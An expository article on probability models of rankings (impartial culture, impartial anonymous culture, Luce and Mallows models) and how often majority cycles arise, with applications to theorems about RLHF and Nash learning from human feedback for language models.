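# Mallows, Pólya urn and single-peaked models as alternatives to uniform random rankings

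## Rankings, majority cycles and the uniform model

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, a *culture* is a probability distribution from which people's rankings of some options are drawn. How often majority voting fails to produce a winner depends on the culture. The usual culture makes every ranking equally likely. The Mallows, Pólya urn and single-peaked models are well-known alternatives that each give the rankings some structure.

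The choice now matters for language models as well as elections. Developers ask annotators to compare a model's responses to the same prompt, then train the model towards the preferred ones. Theorems about what this training can achieve need an assumption about how annotators' rankings vary. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) adopted the uniform assumption from voting theory and also proved results for a broader family that contains it. How well such theorems apply to real systems depends on how closely real annotators' rankings match the assumption.

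### Three annotators, three responses

Let n be the number of responses and m the number of annotators. (Most papers on voting use the two letters the other way round, and write of candidates and voters.) Each annotator ranks all n responses from best to worst without ties. The list of everyone's rankings is a *profile*. Here is one with three annotators and the responses A, B and C:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
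|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each head-to-head vote has a two-to-one winner, but the results form a circle. This is a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described the problem. No annotator has circular preferences; the cycle arises because a different pair of annotators forms each majority.

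A *majority winner*, or Condorcet winner, is a response that beats every other response head to head. The profile above has none. If annotator 3 ranked the responses C, B, A instead, B would beat both A and C and would be the majority winner. With three responses and no tied votes, a profile has either a cycle or a majority winner, but not both. With four or more responses, a profile can have both. For example, D may beat A, B and C while those three form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a profile with no majority winner must contain a cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains three responses that themselves form a cycle, so a search for cycles only needs to check triples.

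The *swap distance* between two rankings, also known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of responses that they order differently. Annotators 1 and 2 disagree about A and B and about A and C, but both put B above C, so the distance between their rankings is 2. Two opposite rankings of n responses have the largest possible distance, n(n − 1)/2, which is 3 for three responses.

### How often cycles occur if every ranking is equally likely

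Under *impartial culture* (IC), each annotator independently draws one of the n! rankings of n responses with equal probability. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, all equally likely.

Of the 216 possible profiles, 12 produce a majority cycle, which is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. Suppose the majorities rank A over B, B over C and C over A. Each majority requires at least two of the three annotators, so the cycle requires at least six votes. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three links, because agreeing with all three would make it circular. The three annotators can therefore cast at most six such votes, so each must disagree with exactly one link, and each with a different one. Only the three rankings in the table meet this condition, and they can be assigned to the three annotators in six ways. The cycle in the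 opposite direction adds six more profiles, for a total of 12.

The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this count in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952). He also found that the share of cyclic profiles rises slowly with more voters, to 7.0% with five and 8.4% with twenty-five, towards a limit just under 9%. The limit follows from the normal distribution. Each annotator can be given a score of +1 for ranking A above B and −1 otherwise, and a second score in the same way for A against C. Under IC both scores average zero. They agree when A comes first or last, which happens two times in three, and differ when A comes in the middle, so their product averages 1/3. Over many annotators the two totals behave like normal variables with correlation 1/3. A is the majority winner when both totals are positive, which has probability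 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), about 30.4%. B and C have the same chance, so a winner exists about 91.2% of the time and a cycle occurs about 8.8% of the time.

Guilbaud's own, equivalent expression for the limit is 1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3) = 0.0877…. According to Monjardet, in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, English-language authors cited the work mainly for this formula, although Guilbaud's only account of its derivation was a remark about "the usual methods". *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) extends the calculation to any number of options. It also reports that, for three options, the exact chance of a majority winner is close to its limit when the number of voters is odd but well below it when the number is even, because tied votes can then prevent an option from winning.

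The large-group figure depends on IC's assumption that the population splits exactly 50–50 on every pair, which leaves each majority in a sample to chance, however large the sample. If the population instead leans 51 to 49 on every pair, a sample of a hundred thousand will almost certainly reproduce those leanings, and the chance of a cycle will be close to zero, or close to one if the leanings themselves form a cycle. With three or five annotators, the same lean hardly changes the chance of a cycle. Cycle estimates under IC are therefore less sensitive to a slight lean for a handful of annotators than for an electorate, though a strong lean would change them in either case.

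### A second meaning of "equally likely"

*Impartial anonymous culture* (IAC) makes every tally equally likely, rather than every profile. A tally records how many annotators hold each ranking but not who they are. When m annotators rank three responses, there are "m + 5 choose 5" possible tallies, as Schürmann (2011) explains in *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*. With three annotators there are 56 tallies, and two of them are cyclic, one for each direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore 2 in 56, or 3.6%, compared with 5.6% under IC.

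The difference comes from how many profiles produce each tally. Six profiles produce the same cyclic tally, because the three annotators can trade places, but only one produces a given unanimous tally. So all three annotators agree in 6 of the 216 profiles, under 3%, but in 6 of the 56 tallies, nearly 11%. The annotators' rankings are also not independent under IAC, where two annotators hold the same ranking with probability 2/7, compared with 1/6 under IC.

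Gehrlein and Fishburn (1976), in *Condorcet's paradox and anonymous preference profiles*, worked out the consequences for larger groups. With three responses and an odd number m of annotators, the chance of a majority winner under IAC is

(15/16) × (m + 3)² / ((m + 2)(m + 4)),

which falls towards 15/16 as m grows. The chance of a cycle thus rises towards 1/16, or 6.25%. Subtracting their figures for a majority winner from one gives the following comparison:

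| Annotators | Chance of a cycle under IC | Chance of a cycle under IAC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| 17 | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Limit | 8.8% | 6.25% |

Gehrlein and Fishburn attribute the gap to the sizes of the groups of voters who share a ranking. IC gives more probability to tallies in which the six groups are about equal, and these tallies produce cycles more often than those in which one or two groups dominate.

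The two models, IC and IAC, are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues introduce the three-response case with a simulation in which about 6% of all possible divisions of a population among the six rankings are cyclic. Giving every division equal probability is the large-group version of IAC, so their 6% matches the IAC limit of 1/16. Their theorems assume IC, for which the figure is 8.8%. With more than a few responses the distinction matters less, because IC and IAC then generate very similar profiles.

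### Why the uniform model persists

Guilbaud used IC as a reference point, not as a description of voters. Recorded examples of the paradox were too isolated to show how often it occurred, so he counted all the possible cases instead. If cycles occurred much more often than one time in ten over a long run of real decisions, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause.

Researchers still defend the model in roughly this way. IC has no parameters to set, so any two experiments that use it with the same numbers of voters and options draw from the same distribution, and their results can be compared directly. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) largely accepts this use of IC as a "common yardstick". Its reviewers examined papers from three large AI conferences, most of them published between 2010 and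 2023, and found 130 that ran experiments on ranked elections. IC appeared in 54.6% of these, the Mallows model in 28.5%, the urn model in 15.3% and single-peaked elections in 9.2%. Models that place voters and candidates at points in space appeared in 20%. The shares overlap because many papers use several models. The reviewers were worried about the 16.2% of papers that used only IC, since they consider it "highly unrealistic".

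In their survey, Boehmer and colleagues single out experiments with at most fifty voters and at least as many candidates as voters, where the aim is typically to recover an objective order of quality from several imperfect judges. A few annotators ranking many responses from a language model to a prompt fit that description fairly well. Researchers used IC even more often for these elections than for those of other sizes, and seldom used the Mallows model, which Boehmer and colleagues call the natural choice for them.

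Another defence of IC is that it is a worst case, so if cycles are rare under IC, they should be rarer still among real people. For three options and an unlimited number of voters, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that IC gives the highest chance of a cycle among cultures with no circular majority preference built into them. Without that condition, the claim is false. If three annotators each draw one of the three rankings in the first table with equal probability, they form a cycle 2 times in 9, four times as often as under IC. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, proved that no culture makes a majority winner less likely than this kind of rotating one, for any number of options and any odd number of independent voters. A departure from uniformity can therefore raise or lower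 the chance of a cycle, depending on the kind of departure.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns annotators' comparisons into a numerical score, the reward. Developers usually fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ to be

P(y over y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))),

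where r(y) is the reward of y. Equal rewards give an even split, and a reward one point higher gives a preference of about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model's *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it produces each response, so that the average reward rises, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Numbers cannot run in a circle, so no reward can reproduce a majority cycle. Fitted to the cyclic profile in the first table, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, where the annotators in fact divided two to one.

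*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, does not use a reward. Developers train a second model to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another, then look for a policy that no rival policy beats in expected pairwise preference. Such a policy is one player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium. For the cyclic profile, it produces A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, like the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is a majority winner and no vote is tied, the equilibrium policy always produces that response. Cycles therefore limit what RLHF can represent, while NLHF leads to one answer or several depending on whether a majority winner exists. Under IC, both problems change sharply as the number of responses grows, and cycles become almost certain.

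### What uniform rankings leave out

People share many of the causes of their preferences. Sauermann gives the example of friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. Some rentals are better than others, and most of the group will notice. The Mallows model describes this kind of *shared standard*, with individual rankings scattered around one common order. The friends may also differ in a regular way, with beach lovers ranking the seaside rentals high and hikers ranking them low. Rankings are single-peaked when the options lie along a *common dimension* like this and each person likes an option less the further it is from a personal favourite. IC also fails to account for *repeated opinions*. Ten responses can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so two annotators who draw rankings uniformly will almost never agree exactly. But people who belong to the same party or bloc, or who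 follow the same instructions, may well submit identical lists. The Pólya urn model produces such repetition by making each ranking more likely once somebody has drawn it.

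## What uniform rankings imply for training language models

Liu and colleagues conclude that when annotators rank many responses to a prompt uniformly at random, almost certainly no reward can agree with all of the annotators' majority preferences, so RLHF must misrepresent some of those preferences. They also conclude that almost certainly no response beats all the others, so NLHF ends with a policy that varies its answers. The part of each argument about training holds for any set of rankings, but the probability depends on the culture.

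### Why a cycle rules out a reward

A reward *captures* the annotators' preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. This is a weak requirement, because the size of the gap does not matter and the reward need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Even so, Liu and colleagues prove that, if no vote is tied, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle.

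If scores agree with every majority, the majorities cannot form a cycle, because, as already noted, scores cannot keep decreasing around a loop. Conversely, any set of responses without tied votes can be arranged in a line in which each response beats the next. If there are no cycles, each response also beats everything further down the line, because a later response that beat an earlier one would close a loop. Scores that decrease along the line therefore agree with every majority.

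This standard puts few limits on the form of the reward but allows no errors. One cycle of three among a thousand responses counts as a failure, even if a reward could order nearly all the other pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues leave open how large the error is but suggest that it may depend on the number and structure of the cycles.

### How quickly cycles become certain

Under IC, with at least three annotators and n responses, they prove that

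P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of annotators. The proof for three annotators is short. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. Under IC, the way annotators order one group carries no information about how they order another. Each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, so the chance that none of them does is 17/18 multiplied by itself once for every group.

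By this bound, the chance of a cycle is at least 16% with 10 responses, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300. The true chance is higher because the bound leaves out triples that mix responses from different groups. With 10 responses, it uses only three of the 120 triples.

Under IC the cycles are also large. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it, so a majority winner is a Smith set of one. In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) proved that, for any fixed odd number of annotators from three upwards, the Smith set contains every response with probability approaching one as n grows. When it does, a single majority cycle runs through all the responses. Most of the exceptions are profiles in which one response beats all the others or loses to all the others. The failure of the reward therefore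 extends beyond a few triples, at least when rankings are uniform and there are many responses.

### When NLHF settles on one response

NLHF can represent a cycle, so Liu and colleagues ask instead whether the trained policy gives several answers or only one. If there is a majority winner, the equilibrium policy always gives it. If no vote is tied, the policy always gives the same response only when that response is a majority winner. Suppose a policy always gives response A, and some response B beats A. A rival policy that always gives B would then win, so the first policy is not an equilibrium.

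A cycle alone does not produce variety, since a response outside the cycle may beat everything in it. Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium policy gives only responses from the Smith set, but even when that set is large, the policy may not use all of its members. They construct a four-response cycle, with every vote split two to one, in which the policy gives three responses with probability 1/3 each and never gives the fourth.

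What matters for variety, then, is how often a majority winner exists. For a fixed number of annotators m, the chance under IC falls in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. (For even m, the proof allows for additional logarithmic factors.) With three annotators, ⌈3/2⌉ = 2 and the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. The other small cases work in the same way:

| Annotators | Exponent | Chance of a winner with 100 times as many responses |
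|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 | Falls to about 1/10 |
| 4 | 1 − 4/2 = −1 | Falls to about 1/100 |
| 5 | 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 | Falls to about 1/22 |

A rough count explains the exponent. Let h = ⌈m/2⌉. A rival stops A from being the majority winner if at least h annotators rank it above A. Suppose A is in the top fraction x of every annotator's list. A given rival is then above A in h particular lists with probability about xʰ, so the expected number of rivals that stop A is on the order of nxʰ. This is small only if x is at most about n^(−1/h). The chance that all m annotators place A that high is about n^(−m/h). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that there is one is about n^(1 − m/h).

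With three annotators and 10,000 responses, for example, a winner typically has to be in the top 1% of all three lists. The probability of this is one in a million for a given response, so the chance that any response does it is roughly 1%. The exact figure is about 2.8%.

The count also explains why the even case differs. With four annotators, a two–two split leaves A without a majority, so a rival needs only two supporters to block A, as with three annotators. But A now has to do well with four annotators instead of three, so the exponent falls from −1/2 to −1. The exponent is −1 for every even m, and for odd m it approaches −1 as m grows.

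Earlier work deserves most of the credit for the IC result. In 1968 Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured that the chance of a majority winner tends to zero as options are added. Robert May proved this in 1971 and, as Sauermann notes, found the limiting formula for three voters and n options, which is (π^(3/2)/2)/√n, or about 2.78/√n. For five or more voters, the exponent was unknown until Sauermann determined both it and the constant in front for every odd number of voters. With three annotators, the chance of a majority winner is about 26% for 100 responses and 9% for 1,000, which is far from negligible at sizes developers might use.

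These formulas describe only the limit. In *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, Kim and Shin (2026) showed how the probability of a majority winner changes before the limit when the number of voters is odd. Under IC, each additional option makes a majority winner strictly less likely if there are at least three voters, and so does each additional pair of voters if there are at least three options.

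### The Luce model

IC treats all responses as equally good, which is rarely true of a language model's output. Liu and colleagues therefore extend their results to the *Luce model*, which gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ and reduces to IC when all the weights are equal. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked.

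Suppose A has weight 2, and B and C each have weight 1. An annotator puts A first with probability 2/4, and then B ahead of C with probability 1/2, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/4. The opposite ranking, C, B, A, has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Under IC, each would have probability 1/6.

The proofs use another way to generate the same rankings. The annotator draws an independent random waiting time for each response from an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ, then ranks the responses from shortest time to longest. A higher weight means a shorter wait on average. The two procedures agree because the exponential distribution has no memory. Once the shortest time has passed, the remaining waits for the other responses are again independent and exponential with the same rates.

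Independent waiting times mean that separate groups of three still behave independently, so the argument about cycles carries over. If all weights lie between two positive constants, A and B, with B the larger, then each of the six rankings of a triple has probability at least A²/(6B²). Three annotators, or any number from five upwards, therefore produce a cycle in a given triple with probability at least (A²/(6B²))ᵐ, and enough triples make a cycle almost certain. (Four annotators need groups of four, because a three-response cycle would require more votes than they can cast.)

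This guarantee is much weaker than the one for IC. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound reaches 50% at about 29,000 responses with three annotators and about 17 million with five. Actual cycle rates should be far higher because the bound counts only one arrangement of rankings per triple. Still, its dependence on m suggests that unequal weights and larger panels make cycles less likely.

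For majority winners, the proof fixes one response and considers the set of rivals each annotator ranks above it. The response cannot win if h annotators all rank the same rival above it. If the sets are large, this almost certainly happens. If they are small, the response must be near the top of many lists, which with bounded weights is about as rare as under IC. Liu and colleagues conclude that the exponent stays at 1 − m/⌈m/2⌉ for any bounded weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Sauermann's proof had relied on all rankings being equally likely.

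The result describes the limit as the number of responses grows, and its explicit upper bound is uninformative at ordinary sizes. Even with equal weights and three annotators, the bound stays above 1 until there are roughly 10³⁰ responses, so the evidence at realistic sizes comes from simulation. Liu and colleagues took three to six annotators and 100 to 400 responses, gave one response a higher weight than the rest, and counted how often it was the majority winner in a million trials per setting. Its chance of winning closely matched the predicted rate of decline, n^(−m/⌈m/2⌉), which is the rate for a single response before summing over all n. However, the simulation covered only settings close to IC. All the other responses had equal weights, and the largest advantage was a factor of about 1.65, enough for the favoured response to beat a given rival in 62% of individual comparisons.

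Liu and colleagues also allow a minority of annotators to depart from the model and hold any rankings, coordinated or not, as long as these are independent of everyone else's. The chance of a winner still tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows, if enough of the panel follows a Luce model with bounded weights. A panel of five can include one such annotator, and the upper bound on the chance of a winner then falls as n^(−1/3). A panel of 101 can include 49 such annotators, but the bound then falls only as n^(−1/51), so halving it takes about two quadrillion times as many responses.

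### What bounded weights rule out

However far apart the bounds on the weights are, they must stay fixed as responses are added, and this excludes any response that remains a clear favourite. Suppose the best response has ten times the weight of every other. It beats any single rival 91% of the time, but an annotator puts it first among 1,000 responses only about 1% of the time, because each of the other 999 has a 9% chance of beating it.

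Many prompts instead have one correct answer that annotators can recognise, and adding another thousand wrong answers should not make the correct one lose. A Luce model can describe this only if the correct answer's weight grows with the number of wrong answers, or if the wrong answers get steadily worse.

In a Luce model where each response has half the weight of the one before, the smallest weight shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the theorem no longer applies. Every annotator puts the top response first with probability above 1/2, however long the list is. With three annotators, the chance that at least two do so is also above 1/2, so the chance of a majority winner never falls below 1/2. Cycles still become almost certain as n grows, because any three neighbouring responses have the same fixed chance of forming one. The conclusion about RLHF therefore still holds in this example, but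 the one about NLHF fails because the NLHF policy would often settle on a single answer.

The Luce model also assumes that all annotators share one set of weights and differ only by chance, so it cannot represent two groups with different tastes.

### Many responses or many annotators

All the results so far hold the number of annotators fixed and let the number of responses grow. Research on elections usually does the reverse, with a few candidates and a growing electorate. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025), which is mainly about large electorates, calls May's and Sauermann's setting the "diametrically opposite case". Berchenko and Liu justify this setting by pointing to RLHF, where a fixed panel of annotators judges a very large pool of possible outputs.

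Under IC, the choice of regime matters less than one might expect, because cycles and missing winners are common in both regimes when there are many options. For a fixed number of options, the chance of a majority winner approaches a limit between zero and one as the number of voters grows. The formulas collected in Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* put this limit at about 91% for three options, 82% for four, 75% for five and 68% for six. The limit tends to zero as options are added, a result also found by May, and the paper gives a simpler proof of it.

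Under a Luce model with unequal weights, the regimes lead to opposite results. Comparing two exponential waiting times shows that an annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. The population therefore has no cycles, and a reward describes it perfectly. If n is fixed and the weights all differ, then as the panel grows, the majority preference between each pair of responses comes to match the order of their weights. The cycles disappear, and the response with the highest weight becomes the majority winner.

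The cycles in the theorem for the Luce model thus arise by chance from sampling a finite panel. They matter if the developers want to represent the preferences of these particular m people, because no reward can capture a cycle. But if the m people are a sample from a wider public that follows a Luce model, a suitable reward exists for that public, and RLHF uses a formula of the right form to find it.

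The theorem can still hold for any fixed panel because bounded weights get closer together as responses are added. If 100 responses have weights spread over a tenfold range in equal proportional steps, neighbouring weights differ by about 2.4%, and annotators prefer the better of two neighbours only 50.6% of the time. It takes about 30,000 annotators for that 0.6-point margin over 50% to reach twice the standard error of the vote share, and this is for one pair out of many. Adding enough responses makes cycles likely for any fixed panel, although a large enough panel makes them rare for any fixed set of unequal weights.

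Philosopher Christian List argued that if one option is objectively best and each voter is even slightly more likely to choose it than any other, a large enough group will almost certainly make it the majority winner. In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001), he proved that with three options, much smaller leans than the earlier 51 to 49 can still make the probability of a cycle approach zero or one as the group grows. He considers zero the more typical limit and calls IC "a rather unstable limiting case".

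Tsetlin and colleagues prove in two steps that IC is the worst case for cycles among non-circular cultures with three options and unlimited voters. First, when the population's majorities are not circular, cycles can persist in large samples only if all three pairs are exactly tied in the population. Second, IC produces the most cycles among cultures with these ties. The result also covers voters who are indifferent between some options, but it remains a conjecture for more than three options.

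Their theorem gives little assurance that small panels will avoid cycles, as they point out. In their counterexample, slightly more than half of the population ranks the options A, B, C, and the rest divides equally between C, A, B and B, C, A. The population prefers A to B, B to C and, barely, A to C, so it has no cycle. But a sample can easily reverse the narrow majority for A over C and create one. With three annotators this happens about 19% of the time, compared with 5.6% under IC. With larger panels the chance approaches one half, as long as that majority is narrow enough for the size of the panel.

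### From the limit to actual training

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, contrary to their assumptions, annotators typically rank only a few responses and developers stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. The theorems also let the penalty for moving away from the original model shrink to zero. In practice, RLHF therefore tends to narrow the range of a model's answers without reducing them to one.

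The first gap changes the numbers greatly. With three annotators and four responses, a majority winner exists in 8 out of 9 profiles under IC, and the chance of a cycle is between 11% and 22%. If only those four responses mattered, a reward could usually capture the annotators' preferences, and NLHF would usually settle on one response. The argument for the large-n regime is that a language model can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt, and training affects all their probabilities. Annotators never rank most of those responses, so the theorems describe the rankings they would give if asked.

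IC and the Luce model with bounded weights behave almost identically, and Liu and colleagues also ask whether other distributions do the same. They suggest trying rankings drawn from permutons, which describe the large-scale shape of very long random rankings. They also leave open what happens if the numbers of annotators and responses grow together.

The behaviour cannot extend to every culture. If everyone holds the same ranking, there is always a majority winner and never a cycle. The rotating culture described earlier, with the circle extended to n responses, is the other extreme. For three annotators, Sauermann's formula gives it about a 3/n chance of a majority winner, or 3% for 100 responses, compared with 26% under IC.

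## The Mallows model: noise around one central ranking

The Mallows model, introduced by the statistician Colin Mallows in 1957, starts from a *central ranking* of the responses and makes every other ranking less likely the further it is from the central one. A single number sets where the model falls between annotators who all hold the same ranking and annotators who draw rankings uniformly at random, as under impartial culture (IC).

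### The formula

Let d be the swap distance between a ranking and the central ranking. Each annotator independently draws a ranking, with probability

P(ranking) = φᵈ / Z,

where φ is the *dispersion parameter*, a number between 0 and 1. Each additional pair that a ranking orders differently from the centre multiplies its probability by φ. At φ = 1 the distance makes no difference and the model is IC. At φ = 0 only the central ranking can occur.

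Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all n! rankings, but it reduces to a short product:

Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) ⋯ (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹).

The formula also has an exponential form, exp(−λd)/Z, with λ = −ln φ. Some papers, including *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025), use the letter φ for this λ, so a high φ there means close agreement.

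With three responses, the central ranking A, B, C and φ = 0.5, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the six probabilities are:

| Ranking | Pairs swapped | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 = 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

Adding up the rows gives the pairwise preferences. An annotator prefers A to B with probability 14/21, or 2/3, and B to C with the same probability. They prefer A to C with probability 16/21, or 0.762.

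For neighbours in the central ranking the probability is always 1/(1 + φ). For responses g places apart it is

(g + 1)/(1 − φᵍ⁺¹) − g/(1 − φᵍ),

which does not depend on how many other responses there are. With φ = 0.5 it rises to 0.895 at four places and 0.992 at nine.

Like the Mallows model, the Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1 puts A first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) describes how both models can build a ranking by repeated choice from the top. The two differ only after an annotator has put B first. In the Luce model, A then comes next with probability 4/5, because it still has four times the weight of C. In the Mallows model, the probability is 2/3, because A and C are neighbours once B is gone. The Mallows model uses only the order of the responses, so it cannot make A far better than B while B and C are almost equal.

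### Drawing a ranking

Mallows explained the model with a judge who compares every pair of responses separately. The judge gets each comparison wrong with the same probability p, below 1/2, and starts again if the results contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows formula with φ = p/(1 − p), so φ = 0.5 means each comparison has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) traces the idea to Condorcet, who in 1785 imagined voters making independent errors about a correct order of policies.

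With three responses and p = 1/3, the judge has to start again 2 times in 9. Two thirds of the discarded results have C above A, so discarding them raises the probability of ranking A over C from 2/3, the judge's accuracy on any single comparison, to 0.762. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns against confusing these two probabilities.

The procedure is hopeless for longer lists. With ten responses and φ = 0.5, only about one attempt in 280,000 gives a consistent ranking. *Repeated insertion*, which Jean-Paul Doignon and colleagues introduced in 2004, never has to start again. It takes the responses in their central order and inserts them one at a time. With φ = 0.5:

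1. Start a list with A.
2. Insert B below A with probability 2/3, or above A with probability 1/3.
3. Insert C last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7, or first with probability 1/7.

In general, the i-th response moves up past k of those already in the list with probability φᵏ/(1 + φ + … + φⁱ⁻¹), whatever their current order. For example, to produce B, C, A, B must go above A and then C between them, which has probability 1/3 × 2/7 = 2/21, as in the table. The method works because each response passed adds one swapped pair, so the numerators multiply to φᵈ, and the denominators multiply to Z.

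### The most likely central ranking

Developers would have to estimate the centre from the annotators' rankings. If a candidate centre has total swap distance D to the m rankings in the profile, the probability of the profile is φᴰ/Zᵐ. Z is the same for every candidate, so for any φ between 0 and 1 the most likely centre is the ranking with the smallest D. This is the *Kemeny ranking*, named after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 as a way of combining votes. Lu and Boutilier recount that Condorcet had already proved the result for three options and that Peyton Young later extended it to any number.

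D can also be counted pair by pair, with one point for each annotator who orders the pair the other way. Without cycles or tied votes, the ranking that agrees with every majority has the smallest D, and any reward that captures the annotators' preferences gives the same order. If there is a cycle, the Kemeny ranking must contradict at least one majority. In the cyclic profile from the first section, the three annotators' own rankings each have D = 4 and the other three rankings each have D = 5. The annotators' rankings are therefore tied as the most likely centre, and under the Mallows model the cycle arose by chance in sampling around one centre.

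Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to *Choosing to Rank*, the problem is NP-hard even for a profile of four rankings. The difficulty comes from long lists. When there are only a few responses to rank, a computer can check every possible ranking.

The most likely φ is the one for which the expected distance from the centre equals the average distance in the profile. With small panels this estimate is too low, because the Kemeny ranking is chosen to be as close to the data as possible. Suppose three annotators rank three responses uniformly at random, so that the true φ is 1. The estimate is about 0.83 if their rankings form a cycle and at most 0.57 otherwise, which looks like substantial agreement. Pooling many prompts does not remove this bias if each prompt has its own centre to estimate.

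The meaning of a central ranking depends on the question. Lu and Boutilier contrast a web search for the symptoms of norovirus, where users should largely agree on which pages are informative, with a group choosing a restaurant, where people's tastes differ. For a factual prompt, it may be reasonable to treat the central ranking as the correct order and departures from it as errors. For a request for a poem, the same calculation gives a compromise between tastes, and there may be no correct order to estimate.

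### The same φ for 5 and for 50 responses

It seems natural to keep φ fixed when comparing short and long lists. But Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, show that the same φ then stands for very different amounts of disagreement. For φ below 1, the expected swap distance from the centre is

E(d) = nφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφⁱ/(1 − φⁱ), summed over i from 1 to n.

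The expected number of swapped pairs grows at most in proportion to n, while the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, grows with the square of n, so the expected share of swapped pairs goes to zero. Repeated insertion shows why, since with φ = 0.5 a new response passes fewer than one other on average, even if there are hundreds above it.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections*, had calculated the φ needed to keep the share constant. The last column of this table gives their values for a share of 25%, half of what uniform rankings produce:

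| Responses | Pairs swapped with φ = 0.5 | φ needed for 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.8% | 0.504 |
| 10 | 16.2% | 0.653 |
| 20 | 9.1% | 0.784 |
| 50 | 3.9% | 0.899 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.946 |

Estimates of φ from lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and estimates φ at 0.5 for the first set and 0.9 for the second. These values mean that, on average, 25% of pairs are swapped in the first set and 35% in the second, but the company might conclude from φ alone that opinion on the provocative set is far more divided.

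Simulations that draw φ uniformly from 0 to 1 have the related problem that most of their annotators agree closely. With 100 responses, nearly 95% of the values drawn give fewer than 25% swapped pairs.

### Normalized dispersion

The remedy is to fix the amount of disagreement and let φ follow from it. *Normalized dispersion* is the expected swap distance from the centre divided by its value under IC:

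norm-φ = E(d) / (n(n − 1)/4).

Norm-φ runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for uniformly random ones, and the expected share of swapped pairs is half of norm-φ. The last column of the table thus corresponds to norm-φ = 0.5. No formula is known for computing φ from norm-φ, but E(d) rises with φ, so a computer can find φ by repeatedly halving the search range.

For long lists, Boehmer and colleagues prove that φ is close to 1 − h/n, where h depends only on norm-φ. It is the solution of

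∫₀¹ (1/h − s/(eˢʰ − 1)) ds = norm-φ/4.

For norm-φ = 0.5, h is about 5.7. The approximation gives φ = 0.943 for 100 responses (close to the 0.946 in the table) and 0.994 for 1,000.

Adding a response also has different effects in the two versions. In the classic version, with φ fixed, the new response goes to the bottom of the central ranking and the preferences among the others do not change. With φ = 0.5, the best response comes first in about half of all rankings, whether there are 5 responses or 100. With norm-φ fixed, adding a response moves all the responses closer together. At norm-φ = 0.5, the best response comes first 51% of the time among 5 responses but 5% among 100, and the better of two neighbours ranks higher 66% of the time among 5 responses but 51% among 100. The best response still beats the worst about 98% of the time in long lists.

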